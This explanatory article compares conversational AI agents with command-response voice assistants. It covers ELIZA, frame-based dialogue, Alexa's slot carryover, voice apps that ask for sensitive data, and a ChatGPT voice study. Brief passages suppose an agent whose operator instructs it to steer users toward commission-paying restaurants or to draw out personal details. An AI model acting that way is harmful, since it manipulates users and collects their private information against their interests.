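# Conversational AI agents and command-response voice assistants: context, questioning, persuasion and safety

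## What separates a conversation from a command

A conversational agent, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that interprets each message in the context of the conversation so far and can take the lead. A command-response assistant maps each spoken request to one action and mostly treats the next request as new. Siri, launched on Apple's iPhone 4S in 2011, and Alexa, launched with Amazon's Echo speaker in 2014, began as command-response assistants.

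The difference matters for safety because of a common claim that a program can more easily draw out private information, change beliefs or steer purchases if it keeps track of the conversation and has facts about the user. Testing that claim means separating features that usually come together in one product. To see what these features are, suppose someone wants a table for four on Friday at seven, then decides that eight would be better.

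With a command-response assistant, the user says, "Book a table for four at Luigi's on Friday at seven." The software matches this sentence to the action of booking a table, picks out the party size, restaurant, day and time, sends the request and confirms it. Then the user says, "Actually, make it eight." This sentence doesn't mention a restaurant or a booking, and the assistant has kept nothing from the previous request to fill them in. It may report that it did not understand, or it may set an alarm for eight o'clock. The user has to give a complete new command, "Change my Friday booking at Luigi's to eight," which works only if the developers also programmed an action for changing bookings.

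With a conversational agent, the user can begin by mentioning only that four people need dinner on Friday. The agent has a record from a conversation last month that one friend can't eat shellfish, so it asks whether that friend is coming and which part of town suits the group. The user answers both questions in one sentence, and the agent suggests two restaurants. The user asks whether the nearer one is too loud for an 80-year-old guest, gets an answer and picks it, and the agent books a table for seven o'clock. When the user adds, "Actually, make it eight," the agent takes "it" to mean the booking, finds no table free at eight, and proposes either 8:15 or the other restaurant.

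### Five differences

*Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021), a chapter of a textbook on language processing, defines a turn as a single contribution by one speaker. The command-response errand took six turns, but they formed three separate pairs of request and reply. The conversational agent's turns were connected, most obviously because of context, which is whatever a system takes into account beyond the current message. Context includes earlier turns, stored facts, the contents of a screen and the user's files. Without it, a system can't interpret a request like "Make it eight."

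Initiative is the power to decide what comes up next. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a reporter interviewing a chef holds the initiative because the reporter asks the questions. The user of a simple search engine has all the initiative. A telephone system has it when it asks a question and does nothing else until the caller answers, which callers find maddening. People talking to each other pass the initiative back and forth, which researchers call mixed initiative. In the dinner conversation, the agent raised the shellfish and the user raised the noise. Jurafsky and Martin judged in 2021 that mixed initiative was very difficult for software to achieve, but agents built on language models now manage it routinely.

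The shellfish question also depended on knowing this particular user, which is separate from following the conversation. A system can follow a long conversation with a stranger, or keep a user's home address on file while forgetting each request immediately. For *What Makes a Good Conversation?*, Clark, Pantidi and colleagues (2019) interviewed 17 people at a university about talking with other people and with machines. The interviewees said that people build common ground together, but with a machine they reduced it to personalization, in which the system adapts what it says to facts about the user. One rugby fan said that a machine that explained things through rugby analogies would give the impression of common ground.

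The agent also pursued a goal across several turns. It kept trying to seat four people after finding the restaurant full at eight, whereas the assistant's job ended with each confirmation. The goal in this example is the user's own, but an agent run by a restaurant chain could work just as persistently to fill the chain's tables, and the user might not notice much difference from one turn to the next.

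The last difference is the range of topics. The question about noise was not part of booking a table, and a command-response assistant can act only on requests its makers foresaw. Fadilpasic (2026), in *Siri Or Alexa*, compares the two assistants in their heyday to a video-game character's dialogue tree, in which every path is set in advance.

All five properties are matters of degree, and a system can rank high on one and low on another. The terms are also used loosely. Jurafsky and Martin count Siri and Alexa among "conversational agents", while Clark and colleagues report that some researchers thought "conversation" a poor word for what people did with such devices, since the exchanges consisted of a brief question and answer or an instruction and a confirmation. Speech does not separate the two kinds of system, because people can type commands to Siri and talk aloud with ChatGPT. Two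 programs from the era of typewriter terminals show how widely a single system can vary across the five properties.

### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote a program that carried on typed conversations by rearranging the user's own words. In *ELIZA* (1966), he explained the procedure in full, partly so that the program would no longer seem magical.

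ELIZA scanned a sentence from left to right for keywords. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried held about 50. Each keyword had a rank, so in "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I", on the theory that people who say "everybody" usually have somebody in mind. ELIZA replied, "Who in particular are you thinking of". Each keyword also had templates for taking a sentence apart. One template looked for any words, then "you", then any words, then "me". It split "It seems that you hate me" into four pieces: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A matching reassembly rule put the third piece into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The rule would have worked equally well with a nonsense verb. Each template had several such replies, which ELIZA used in rotation to delay repeating itself.

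When a sentence contained no keyword, ELIZA usually replied with a remark such as "Please go on". Alternatively, it could reuse an earlier sentence. Whenever "my" was the highest-ranking keyword in a sentence, the program stored a reworded copy, and it could print the oldest copy when a later sentence contained no keyword. At the end of the most famous ELIZA transcript, a woman types only "Bullies", and ELIZA asks whether that has anything to do with the fact that her boyfriend made her come there, which she had mentioned early on. Apart from these stored sentences, Weizenbaum wrote, the program "throws away each of its inputs".

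The transcript still reads smoothly. Weizenbaum (1967), in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, pointed out that every reply in it except the last answers only the sentence just before, and that the reader supplies any other continuity. The text also had some human editing. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) reports hand-edited records in the MIT archives and a March 1965 version in which the woman hopes to get along with her father, not her mother as in the published text. The transcript is therefore a better guide to how the rules worked than to how a typical session went.

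People confided in ELIZA anyway. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a therapist in the tradition of Carl Rogers, who draws patients out by reflecting their statements back at them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, and so supplies the understanding himself. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched the program being developed for a long time and knew very well what it was, but when she asked to try it, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room.

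Something similar happened at Stanford University when the visiting computer scientist Andrei Yershov used a Doctor program. According to the Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, he typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home, and when the program replied "Tell me about your family", he confided intimate worries about his wife and children in front of other people.

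These are anecdotes, and the setting encouraged people to confide. Weizenbaum told first-time users to imagine a problem they might take to a psychiatrist and to stay in that role, and he noted how quickly the replies deteriorated when someone stepped out of it. Nobody counted how many users disclosed something private. But the secretary and Yershov were the people least likely to mistake the program for a mind, and it had almost no context and no stored facts about either of them. Memory or understanding alone therefore can't explain why these two confided in it. The people whom Clark and colleagues interviewed half a century later, by contrast, described agents as tools, and one said that you can't chat with a chatbot about how you feel and why your morning went badly. Most of them had used voice assistants, though few did so often, and they were predicting their own behaviour in an interview.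 The two kinds of evidence don't directly conflict, because what people expect to tell a machine may differ from what they type when prompted.

Weizenbaum wanted more from the program than an illusion. An extended DOCTOR script could keep track of the topic and interpret the same answer differently as the topic changed. It treated "maybe" as "no" after asking whether a reason was the real one, and as "yes" a few turns later, when the topic was aches and pains. A rewritten ELIZA could also ask for missing information. When a user gave the radius of a ball and asked for its area, the program asked whether to treat the ball as a circle, and when the user said "no", it suggested a sphere. It stored the answer so that it could give the ball's diameter without asking again. This exchange, from 1967, included a clarifying question, which a system asks to meet the user's own request.

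Weizenbaum also hoped that a later ELIZA would gradually build a model of the person typing. If a man said he was unmarried and later mentioned his wife, the program should infer that he was widowed or divorced, or perhaps just confused. Eventually it should also detect his rationalizations and contradictions. Weizenbaum expected that conversations with such a program "would often turn into arguments", so the idea that a machine could use what it knows about a user to argue with them dates back to the first famous chatbot.

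### GUS and the frame

ELIZA could talk about any subject but could not carry out tasks. GUS, which Daniel Bobrow and colleagues described in 1977, handled only air travel planning, and it needed certain facts before it could finish a plan.

In *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain the design that GUS introduced. The program holds a frame, a form with named blanks called slots. Their sample frame for a flight has slots for the departure city, the destination, and the dates and times of departure and arrival. Each slot comes with a question, such as "What day would you like to leave?" Later frame-based systems first work out the intent, the action the user wants, and then look for words that fill the slots. In "Wake me tomorrow at 6", the intent is to set an alarm, and the request also fills the time slot. In the dinner request, the intent is to book a table, and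 the request fills four slots: restaurant, party size, day and time.

If a slot is still empty, the system asks the user to fill it. Early commercial versions simply asked questions until every slot was filled, then looked up the answer in a database and reported it. Some systems also used the next question to confirm an earlier answer. A user who wanted to travel to Shanghai would hear "When do you want to travel to Shanghai?" and could object if the speech recognizer had misheard the city.

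A frame can also carry context from turn to turn. In one of Jurafsky and Martin's examples, a user asks for a cheaper restaurant, and in the next turn says only "Thai food, somewhere downtown". The system's dialogue state, its running estimate of what the user wants, now contains the price, cuisine and area. When the user then asks "Where is it?", the system gives the address of the restaurant it has just named. So a slot-filling program can handle "make it eight" if its designers allowed for corrections and the frame is still open, but it can't handle a question about the noise.

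According to Jurafsky and Martin, this remained the dominant industrial design for over 30 years and reached phones around 2010 in assistants such as Siri. Programs were therefore asking users questions long before mass-market assistants appeared. The two early programs asked questions for different reasons. DOCTOR asked them to keep the user talking, and nothing depended on the answers. A frame-based system asks for whatever its designer has listed as a slot to fill, regardless of why the slot is there. If the designer of a restaurant frame had added a slot for household income, the same software would have asked for that too.

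### Language models and system prompts

Today's conversational agents run on large language models, which are neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers. Developers tune these numbers on vast amounts of text until the model predicts well what comes next. Further training on examples and ratings of good answers makes a helpful reply the likely continuation of a question. The model writes by predicting one short piece of text, adding it to everything so far, and predicting the next. Because the earlier turns are part of that text, designers don't have to write a frame for dinner or a rule for "make it eight".

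The operator, the company that offers the agent to the public, can direct it in ordinary sentences. These instructions form the system prompt, which comes before the user's messages and is usually hidden from the user. A booking service might tell the agent to find tables, discuss only restaurants and ask about allergies. It might also tell the agent to favour restaurants that pay a commission, or to find out what the party is celebrating. A new line of questioning required new keywords and templates in ELIZA and a new slot in a frame-based system, but a language model may need only one more sentence in its system prompt.

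## Siri, Alexa and the single spoken command, 2011 to 2022

For about a decade after Siri's launch in 2011, nobody could give a voice assistant a new task just by writing it a sentence of instructions. Engineers built each assistant as a chain of programs, each passing its output to the next, and kept the intents and slots of frame-based systems such as GUS.

### From wake word to spoken reply

The user begins with a wake word, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Siri", which the device listens for all the time. Most of the remaining work happens on the company's servers. *Echoes of Privacy* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes Alexa, Siri and Google Assistant as cloud services that process recordings forwarded by the speaker or phone.

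On the server, a speech recognizer turns the recording into text. It chooses words based on how well they fit the sound and how likely they are to occur together. *Just ASK*, an account of Alexa's design by Amazon engineers (Kumar, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), explains that the recognizer also favours sentences that suit the application in use. For example, when a horoscope application is open, the recognizer is more likely to transcribe a mumbled word as "Leo" than as "Rio".

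Language-understanding software then chooses a domain, the service that should handle the request, and picks out the intent and slots. *Science innovations power Alexa Conversations dialogue management*, a 2020 post on Amazon's research site, Amazon Science, gives the example "Play 'Rise Up' by Andra Day". The domain is Music and the intent is PlayMusic. "Rise Up" fills the song-name slot, and "Andra Day" the artist slot.

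The assistant can now call a service. Kumar and colleagues compare the intent to a function in a computer program and the slots to the function's inputs. The service plays the song, looks up the forecast or starts the timer, and returns a line of text, a stream of audio or something to show on a screen. Typically a developer has written the text in advance, with gaps for details such as the temperature, and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud.

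Timers suit this design very well. "Set a ten-minute pasta timer" contains the intent and every slot, and users can phrase it in only a limited number of ways. If the recognizer gets the number wrong, the user usually notices the error in the confirmation and can repeat the command. Song titles are harder to recognize, but they come from a catalogue the company has. Neither timer nor song requests depend on earlier ones.

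### Skills

By the mid-2010s, Amazon's software teams wanted voice features faster than its language experts could build them, so the company created the Alexa Skills Kit, a set of tools that let programmers with no training in speech technology write their own voice applications, called skills. Amazon's staff first used the kit to try out ideas, and the company later opened it to outside developers. According to Kumar and colleagues, by November 2017 Alexa had more than 25,000 skills, and developers were adding hundreds every week.

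A horoscope skill from Amazon's documentation shows how much developers still wrote by hand. The developer defines one intent, GetHoroscope, with slots for a star sign and a date. They then write sample sentences with the slots marked, such as "what is the horoscope for {Sign}". The documentation lists four, one of which is just the sign. The developer also sets up a web service that receives the intent and slots from Alexa, finds the right horoscope and sends back the words for Alexa to speak.

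Amazon's software compiled the sample sentences into a recognizer that was certain to accept those exact sentences, and it also trained a statistical model on them to catch other phrasings. Four sentences are very little to learn from, so Amazon supplied ready-made slot types for common things such as dates, along with lists of related words. It also gave up some accuracy to keep training down to minutes, so that developers could test a skill, find the sentences it missed and fix those errors.

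This made it easier to add an ability, but a developer still had to anticipate what users would ask. If a user of the horoscope skill asks whether Thursday is a good day for a job interview, the request fits no intent, and the nearest match is a horoscope for Thursday. To handle the interview question, the developer would have to add an intent, more sample sentences and the code to answer them.

Thousands of skills did not make Alexa a single assistant with a wide range of abilities. Users generally had to name the skill they wanted, either by opening it first ("Open Twitter") or by including its name in the command. While a skill was open, they couldn't use Alexa's own functions. Amazon separated skills this way so that a badly made one could not spoil the rest of Alexa, but Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that this made the interaction less natural.

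### Tracking what the user wants as probabilities

Researchers elsewhere were working on a different weakness, how poorly systems coped with speech recognition errors. *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Young, Gašić and colleagues, 2013) reported that speech recognizers got 15% to 30% of words wrong in many real settings, such as cars and public places. A conventional telephone system accepted the recognizer's output, moved to the next step in a flowchart and relied on hand-written checks to recover from mistakes, which made it expensive to build and easy to break.

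The alternative was to keep several possibilities open. The system holds a probability for every cuisine, rather than recording only that the user wants Thai food, and revises all of them after each turn. These probabilities are the system's dialogue state, which these researchers called its belief state. The mathematical framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), called "partially observable" because the system cannot directly observe what the user wants and has only a sentence it may have recognized incorrectly.

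The rule for revising the probabilities is

$$b'(s') = \eta \; P(o \mid s', a) \sum_{s} P(s' \mid s, a)\, b(s)$$

Here $b(s)$ is the old probability that the user wants $s$, $a$ is the system's last action, and $o$ is the recognizer's output. The sum carries the old probabilities forward, allowing for the chance that the user has changed their mind. The term $P(o \mid s', a)$ is the chance that the recognizer would output $o$ if the user wanted $s'$. The factor $\eta$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

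Suppose a restaurant system covers three cuisines, Thai, Turkish and Italian, and starts with a probability of one third for each. For simplicity, the user does not change their mind, so the sum returns the old probability. The recognizer reports "Thai", which it would do with probability 0.7 if the user said "Thai", 0.2 if they said "Turkish" and 0.1 if they said "Italian". Multiplying each number by one third and rescaling gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, which are now the system's beliefs.

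A probability of 0.7 is too low to act on, so the system asks, "Thai?" The recognizer returns "yes", which has probability 0.9 if Thai is right and 0.1 if it is wrong. Multiplying these by the earlier probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for Thai, 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 for Turkish and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 for Italian. The total is 0.66, so the probability of Thai rises to 0.63 / 0.66, or about 0.95. If the recognizer had returned "no", which has probability 0.1 if Thai is right and 0.9 if it is wrong, Turkish would have become the most likely.

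| Cuisine | At the start | After "Thai" | After "yes" | After "no" instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thai | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.21 |
| Turkish | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Italian | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.26 |

After a "no", the system can ask about Turkish food next without a special routine for corrections. If the user instead repeats "Thai" and the recognizer reports it again, the system's belief in Thai rises from 0.70 to about 0.91. That figure assumes that the two recognitions are independent, which is optimistic, because a recognizer that mishears someone's accent once may well mishear it the same way again.

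The system also needs a policy, a rule that chooses the next action from the current beliefs. Researchers could write one by hand (confirm the request if confidence is below 0.9, otherwise list restaurants) or let the system learn one by trial and error, with points for finishing the task. Learning required a reliable signal of success, and users were poor at giving one. Young and colleagues noted that many people, just to be polite, say a system gave them everything they asked for, while others say it failed when they had expected the impossible. They doubted that learning from live users would work really well until sensors could measure people's emotional state.

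Scale was another obstacle, because even a moderately sized system can have more than ten billion possible states, far too many to update one by one. Thomson and Young (2010), in *Bayesian update of dialogue state*, split the state into slots and linked only those that depend on each other. In their tourist-information system, for example, the type of food matters if the user wants a restaurant but not if they want a hotel. Tracking probabilities worked significantly better than conventional methods, both in simulations and in a trial with people. A policy that the system had learned itself also did best in simulation, though its advantage was less clear with real users.

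In 2010, researchers also tested several competing systems on live calls from the public to Carnegie Mellon University's automated telephone line for Pittsburgh bus information. The university's hand-coded system, refined over years, did slightly better when the speech recognizer made few errors. Two systems based on POMDPs, which use probabilities to handle recognition errors, did better when the recognizer made many, despite their much shorter development.

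### Carrying a slot from one request to the next

Alexa had thousands of skills built by different developers, whereas a bus line has a short list of topics and one team in charge. Alexa's slots for songs, films and times also had no fixed set of values to spread probabilities over. Amazon therefore chose a narrower way to add context, which it was introducing gradually in 2018. In Amazon Science's *How Alexa is learning to converse more naturally*, a user asks how far it is to Redmond and then says, "Find good Indian restaurants there". Alexa has to work out that "there" means Redmond.

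Naik, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Contextual Slot Carryover for Disparate Schemas*, treated this as a series of yes-or-no decisions. The software considers only the slot values that the user or Alexa has already mentioned in the session, rather than millions of possible values, and decides whether to carry each one into the new request.

In their example, the user first asks for the weather in San Francisco, and Alexa reports rain and 42°F. The user then asks, "any mexican restaurants nearby", and Alexa says that La Taqueria is a mile away. Finally, the user says, "thanks, send directions to my phone". The second and third requests both depend on the city from the first, but not on the temperature. The third also depends on the name of the restaurant, which only Alexa has mentioned.

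The skills also use different slot names for the same kind of information. San Francisco fills a slot called WeatherLocation in the weather domain, City in the restaurant search and Town in the directions service. Outside developers could choose any names they liked, so Amazon couldn't keep a master list of equivalents. Instead, the researchers represented each word as a list of numbers, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways, and averaged the numbers for all the values that a slot had held. WeatherLocation and City both tend to hold the names of cities, so their averages are close, and the software can offer a value from one as a candidate for the other.

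A neural network then calculates a probability for each candidate. Its inputs are the current request and intent, the user's earlier requests, Alexa's earlier replies, the candidate itself and how many turns ago the value came up. If the probability is above 0.5, the software carries the slot over.

Naik and colleagues trained and tested the network on about 21,000 examples from a commercial voice assistant, more than half of them about weather or music. Sessions averaged about 2.2 turns, so even if that counts only the user's turns, a typical session was a request and one follow-up. About a fifth of the sessions involved slots with mismatched names. Only about one in twelve candidate slots belonged in the new request, so the network had to learn to reject most of them.

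The researchers measured precision, the share of carried slots that were correct, and recall, the share of needed slots that the software carried. F1 combines the two into one score that is high only when both are high. They compared the network with two simpler methods, one that copied every slot from the most recent turn and one that used hand-written rules, such as carrying over a city when the user says "there".

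| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy every recent slot | 17.0 | 92.5 | 28.7 |
| Hand-written rules | 91.8 | 67.1 | 77.5 |
| Neural network | 75.8 | 94.7 | 84.2 |
| Neural network, within one domain | 78.2 | 95.7 | 86.1 |
| Neural network, across domains | 61.7 | 87.1 | 72.2 |

The network gets the best overall score by carrying more slots. The rules missed a third of the slots that users needed, but 92% of those they carried were right. About a quarter of the slots that the network carried were wrong, rising to almost four in ten between domains. F1 doesn't distinguish between missed slots and wrong ones, though a user might. If Alexa drops a city it needed, it may have to ask for it or visibly fail, whereas if it carries the wrong city, it can send someone directions to a restaurant in another town with no sign of a mistake.

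Amazon's data was also much harder than the data academic groups used. Naik and colleagues ran the same test on a public collection of restaurant dialogues from the Dialog State Tracking Challenge, which Williams, Raux and Henderson describe in *The Dialog State Tracking Challenge Series* as the first shared test for software that tracks the state of a conversation. Copying recent slots scored 77.9 on that collection, and the network scored 97.4. The public dialogues were easier partly because their relevant slots came only from the user's turns. Still, a user who goes from weather to restaurants to directions in three sentences is harder to follow than one who spends a whole call choosing a restaurant.

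The 2018 network decided separately whether to carry over each slot, so it could keep a city but drop its state. A year later, Amazon Science's *Who's on First?* described two networks that considered the slots together, and both outperformed the earlier one.

Although Alexa could not yet hold much of a conversation, the same 2019 post describes how it learned from another kind of context, users' reactions. When someone interrupted Alexa with a new request or rephrased the last one, the software treated this as a sign that it had misunderstood. It combined these signs from many customers to learn which interpretation to substitute, without anyone checking the result. Amazon said that rules learned this way were already correcting millions of misinterpretations every week.

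### Clarifying questions and Alexa Conversations

Slot carryover helps only if the user has already supplied the missing fact. Otherwise, Alexa could ask for it. Kumar and colleagues describe ready-made routines for two familiar kinds of clarifying question, which any developer could add to a skill. If the user says "Get me a cab", Alexa asks where to, and if the answer is "Portland", it checks whether the user means Portland, Oregon.

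Both questions follow a fixed path, which Kumar and colleagues recognized as a limitation. A user might instead answer, "Actually, how much would it cost to the airport?" To handle every such departure, the developer had to write rules for when to ask, when to confirm and what to do if the user changed their mind. These rules were hard to maintain and tended to fail on anything unexpected.

In 2020, Amazon released a public test version of Alexa Conversations, which replaced many of those rules with training data. The developer supplied a few sample dialogues, the functions the skill could call, lists of possible slot values and templates for Alexa's replies. Amazon's software then generated tens of thousands more dialogues between a simulated customer and a simulated Alexa. The customer had a goal, such as booking a flight, and revealed it bit by bit. Alexa collected details, confirmed them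 and asked for any that were missing. Some simulated customers changed their minds, and the software varied the wording, so that "recommend me a movie" could become "I want to watch a movie".

Three neural networks trained on these dialogues use the whole conversation so far, not only the latest request. For "search for flights to Seattle tomorrow", one network labels "Seattle" as a city and "tomorrow" as a date. Another picks the next action, here calling the flight search function. The third fills in that function's inputs with suitable values from the conversation. If the user then books a flight, Alexa reuses the date instead of asking for it again. A separate check prevents the software from calling a function before all its required inputs are filled in.

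A skill built this way could plausibly handle "Actually, make it eight", but not a new topic. According to Amazon Science, the software could choose only among the functions and reply templates that the developer had provided. The order of steps in a conversation had become much more flexible, but the developer still determined the range of topics and the wording of the replies. Amazon illustrated the system with examples like these but published no error rates with them, so it is hard to say how often it worked.

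### What the older assistants collected

Developers could also have their skills ask for personal details. In *Leakage of Sensitive Information to Third-Party Voice Applications*, Bispham, Zard and colleagues (2022) built a chatbot to find out how often this happened. It talked to 1,007 Alexa skills and 1,642 Google Actions, the equivalent applications for Google Assistant, and kept each conversation going as long as it could. The researchers then searched the transcripts for questions that asked for sensitive information.

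They found 24 requests for personal data such as names, addresses and dates of birth, and eight for other sensitive information. That is about one request for every 80 applications. Some requests had an innocent explanation. A divorce lawyer's application asked for the caller's name, and a McDonald's recruitment application asked which country the applicant wanted to work in, after saying it would pass personal data to the company.

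Others were more open-ended. An application called Analyze My Feelings asked users to explain their situation in their own words. Another, Waifu AI, asked how the user felt and then said, "Tell me about your family", the same line that had led Andrei Yershov to confide in a Doctor program at Stanford. Waifu AI continued the conversation even though the researchers' chatbot had been replying with phrases like "Ok, please do".

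The count is probably too low, since the chatbot often gave nonsensical answers that could have ended a conversation before the sensitive questions came up. But it covers only the questions, not what real users said in response or what developers did with those responses. Bispham and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from a question alone how much a user will disclose. "How do you feel?" is harmless if the user says "fine" and sensitive if the user describes a depression. Their chatbot automatically detected 15 of the 24 requests for personal data but only two of the eight other sensitive questions.

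Amazon and Google vetted applications before release, but Bispham and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers got deliberately rule-breaking Alexa skills past Amazon's checks. An application's code also ran on the developer's own server, where its behaviour could change after approval. Bispham and colleagues suggest that the assistant's provider, or a trusted security company, host the code and delete each transcript afterwards, so that developers never see it. They concede that developers might lose interest in making applications if they could no longer learn from the conversations.

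The companies behind the assistants were collecting information too. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran their experiments in 2023 and 2024, just after this period but before Amazon and Apple moved their assistants to language models. They opened new accounts, played recorded questions and commands to each assistant, and then looked up or formally requested the labels the company had attached to each account. Over 20 months they ran 1,171 experiments with 24,530 queries.

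With Alexa, the result depended on the kind of request. The researchers made each account seem interested in one of seven product categories, such as fashion or pet supplies. When they gave commands, such as adding an item to a shopping list, Amazon attached the expected label every time, after about eight days on average. It attached no labels when they asked general questions on the same subjects.

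Google's labels described people more than purchases, and they were often wrong. Of 200 new, unused accounts, 195 already had the labels "homeowner" and "not a parent". After a few weeks of spoken questions typical of a renter, Google correctly changed the label for 80% of the accounts posing as renters. It did so for 70% of those posing as married people and 10% of those posing as people in a relationship. All the accounts posing as parents kept the label "not a parent". Typing the same questions into Google's website worked faster, and across the seven labels that the researchers compared, it produced the right one 63% of the time, compared with 34% for spoken questions.

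The researchers found no labels from Siri, although Apple's privacy policy would have allowed them. This is good evidence that Apple was not building this kind of profile, but it depends on what Apple chose to disclose when asked.

Amazon could learn that someone was interested in pet supplies without a conversation, from a series of commands, even if Alexa handled each one separately. The researchers found the labels in the companies' advertising records but did not test whether the assistants spoke differently to people who had them. They also found that the opt-outs worked. Accounts that opted out of Amazon's personalized advertising saw generic advertisements. When the researchers switched Google's personalization off and then on again a week later, the old labels were gone and had not come back after four weeks.

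## Language models that read the whole conversation, from 2020

Amazon's engineers trained a neural network just to decide which slots to carry over from one request to the next. A large language model writes every reply from the text of the conversation so far, so it doesn't need that network or any list of intents and slots. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, could continue a dialogue on almost any subject if someone typed the opening lines.

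### What the model receives

Suppose a travel company uses a system prompt to instruct its agent to help with trips and keep its replies short. A user asks how far away Redmond is, and the agent replies that it is 15 miles. The user asks for good Indian restaurants there, and the agent suggests Saffron House and the Clay Oven. Then the user asks, "Is the second one open on Mondays?"

To get the third reply, the company's software sends the model a single long text. It starts with a marker that introduces the system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions. The user's question about Redmond and the agent's answer come next, each after a marker showing whose turn it is. The request for restaurants, the two suggestions and the question about Mondays follow in the same way. The text ends with a marker that opens a new turn for the agent, and the model continues from there until it writes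 a marker that closes the turn.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, treat each reply as a function of the whole conversation and any documents found for that turn. For the third reply, this gives

$$\text{third reply} = f(u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, u_3, d_3)$$

Here $f$ is the language model, the $u$ terms are the user's messages, the $a$ terms are the agent's earlier replies, and $d_3$ stands for documents the software looked up for the third turn. Answering the question about Mondays requires such a document because the opening hours aren't in the conversation.

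The model connects "the second one" to the Clay Oven through attention, a calculation central to almost all current language models. For each piece of text, the network calculates how relevant every earlier piece is and mixes in information from the most relevant ones. The model can link "there" to Redmond in the same way. Ordinary text is full of such references, and a model that follows them predicts the next words better, so training strengthens this ability. The model also avoids Alexa's problem of mismatched slot names, because the city stays in the transcript as a word.

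The model keeps no record of its own between replies. If the company's software sent only the last question, the model would have nothing to connect "the second one" to. The software can shorten or reword earlier turns before sending them, without changing what the user sees on the screen.

### The context window

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. Developers measure it in tokens, the short pieces of text a model reads and writes, which average about three-quarters of an English word. GPT-3 had a window of 2,048 tokens, or about 1,500 words, roughly ten minutes of conversation. *CypherTurn* (2026), a test of database queries over several turns, lists Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with windows of a million tokens. That is enough for more than 80 hours of continuous talk, although the system prompt, any documents and the model's own replies must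 also fit in the window.

When a conversation outgrows the window, the software has to leave something out. The simplest method is to drop the oldest turns, but these often include the user's reason for starting the conversation. Alternatively, a model can replace the older turns with a summary. This keeps much more of the conversation, but the model has to write the summary before anyone knows which details will matter. If a user mentions a shellfish allergy early in a long discussion of neighbourhoods, the summary may omit it, and the agent may later recommend an oyster bar with no sign that anything is missing.

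### From predicting text to answering people

A model trained only to predict text works poorly as an assistant. If someone types "How do I get red wine out of a carpet?", it may continue with three more questions about carpets, because lists of questions are common on the web. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) distinguishes earlier models, which finished a sentence, from chat models, which follow instructions. Developers turn a text predictor into a chat model with two further kinds of training.

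The first is instruction tuning. People write sample requests and good replies, and developers train the model to predict those replies.

The second is training on human preferences. People compare two replies to the same request and pick the better one. Developers then train another network, the reward model, to give each reply a score that matches these choices. A common formula for the probability that a person prefers reply $A$ to reply $B$ is

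$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score higher, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. Without the penalty, the model can end up producing strange text that the reward model happens to score well.

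Google announced LaMDA, a model built for dialogue, in 2021 and used people's ratings to train it. LaMDA became famous in 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said publicly that it was sentient. Google denied this, and few people outside the company had used the model. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a free website, and millions of people were soon holding typed conversations with a language model.

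### ChatGPT inside an Alexa skill

The following summer, researchers put ChatGPT into a command-response voice assistant. *User Interaction Patterns and Breakdowns in Conversing with LLM-Powered Voice Assistants* (Mahmood, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alexa skill that passed each transcribed sentence to the model GPT-3.5. The software kept the conversation history and sent it with every request. After saying "Alexa, let's chat", people could keep talking without repeating the wake word.

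The 20 participants, aged 19 to 57, came from around a US university. Each tried three scenarios in July or August 2023. In one, they pretended to have a fever and a cough and asked about causes and medicines. In another, they planned an unexpected free afternoon in Edinburgh. In the third, they discussed whether universities should have their own police forces, and ChatGPT had instructions in its system prompt to take the opposing side and end each turn with a question. The conversations produced 969 pairs of user queries and replies.

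The researchers counted 367 errors, such as Alexa mishearing a word or cutting someone off. Only 110 of them caused a breakdown, meaning that ChatGPT failed to understand what the person wanted, the person got no reply, or the skill shut down.

| Error | Times it happened | Breakdowns |
|---|---|---|
| Alexa transcribed words wrongly | 153 | 28 |
| Alexa interrupted the user | 84 | 24 |
| Alexa caught only part of the speech | 70 | 6 |
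| Alexa failed to pass the speech to ChatGPT | 31 | 31 |
| The skill itself failed | 21 | 21 |

In the other eight cases, someone spoke while Alexa was not listening.

The first three rows total 307 errors in capturing speech, and ChatGPT recovered from 81% of them. One participant asked about an Edinburgh restaurant, the Makars Mash Bar, and what it served. Alexa transcribed this as "makers Nascar what they deserve", yet ChatGPT described the restaurant. Context could not always make up for the error. When someone asked how long it would take to reach a café "by feet", Alexa transcribed "by fitz", and ChatGPT apologized and asked for the address of the café near Fitz. Trip planning produced the most misunderstandings, probably because place names are hard to recognize and guess.

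ChatGPT detected only 12 of its 58 misunderstandings and prompted the user to clarify. In the other 46 cases, the user had to repeat the question or move on. The failures in the last two rows of the table happened in Alexa or in the skill's software, so ChatGPT could do nothing about them. After a shutdown, some participants restarted the whole task, apparently unaware that the conversation history was still there.

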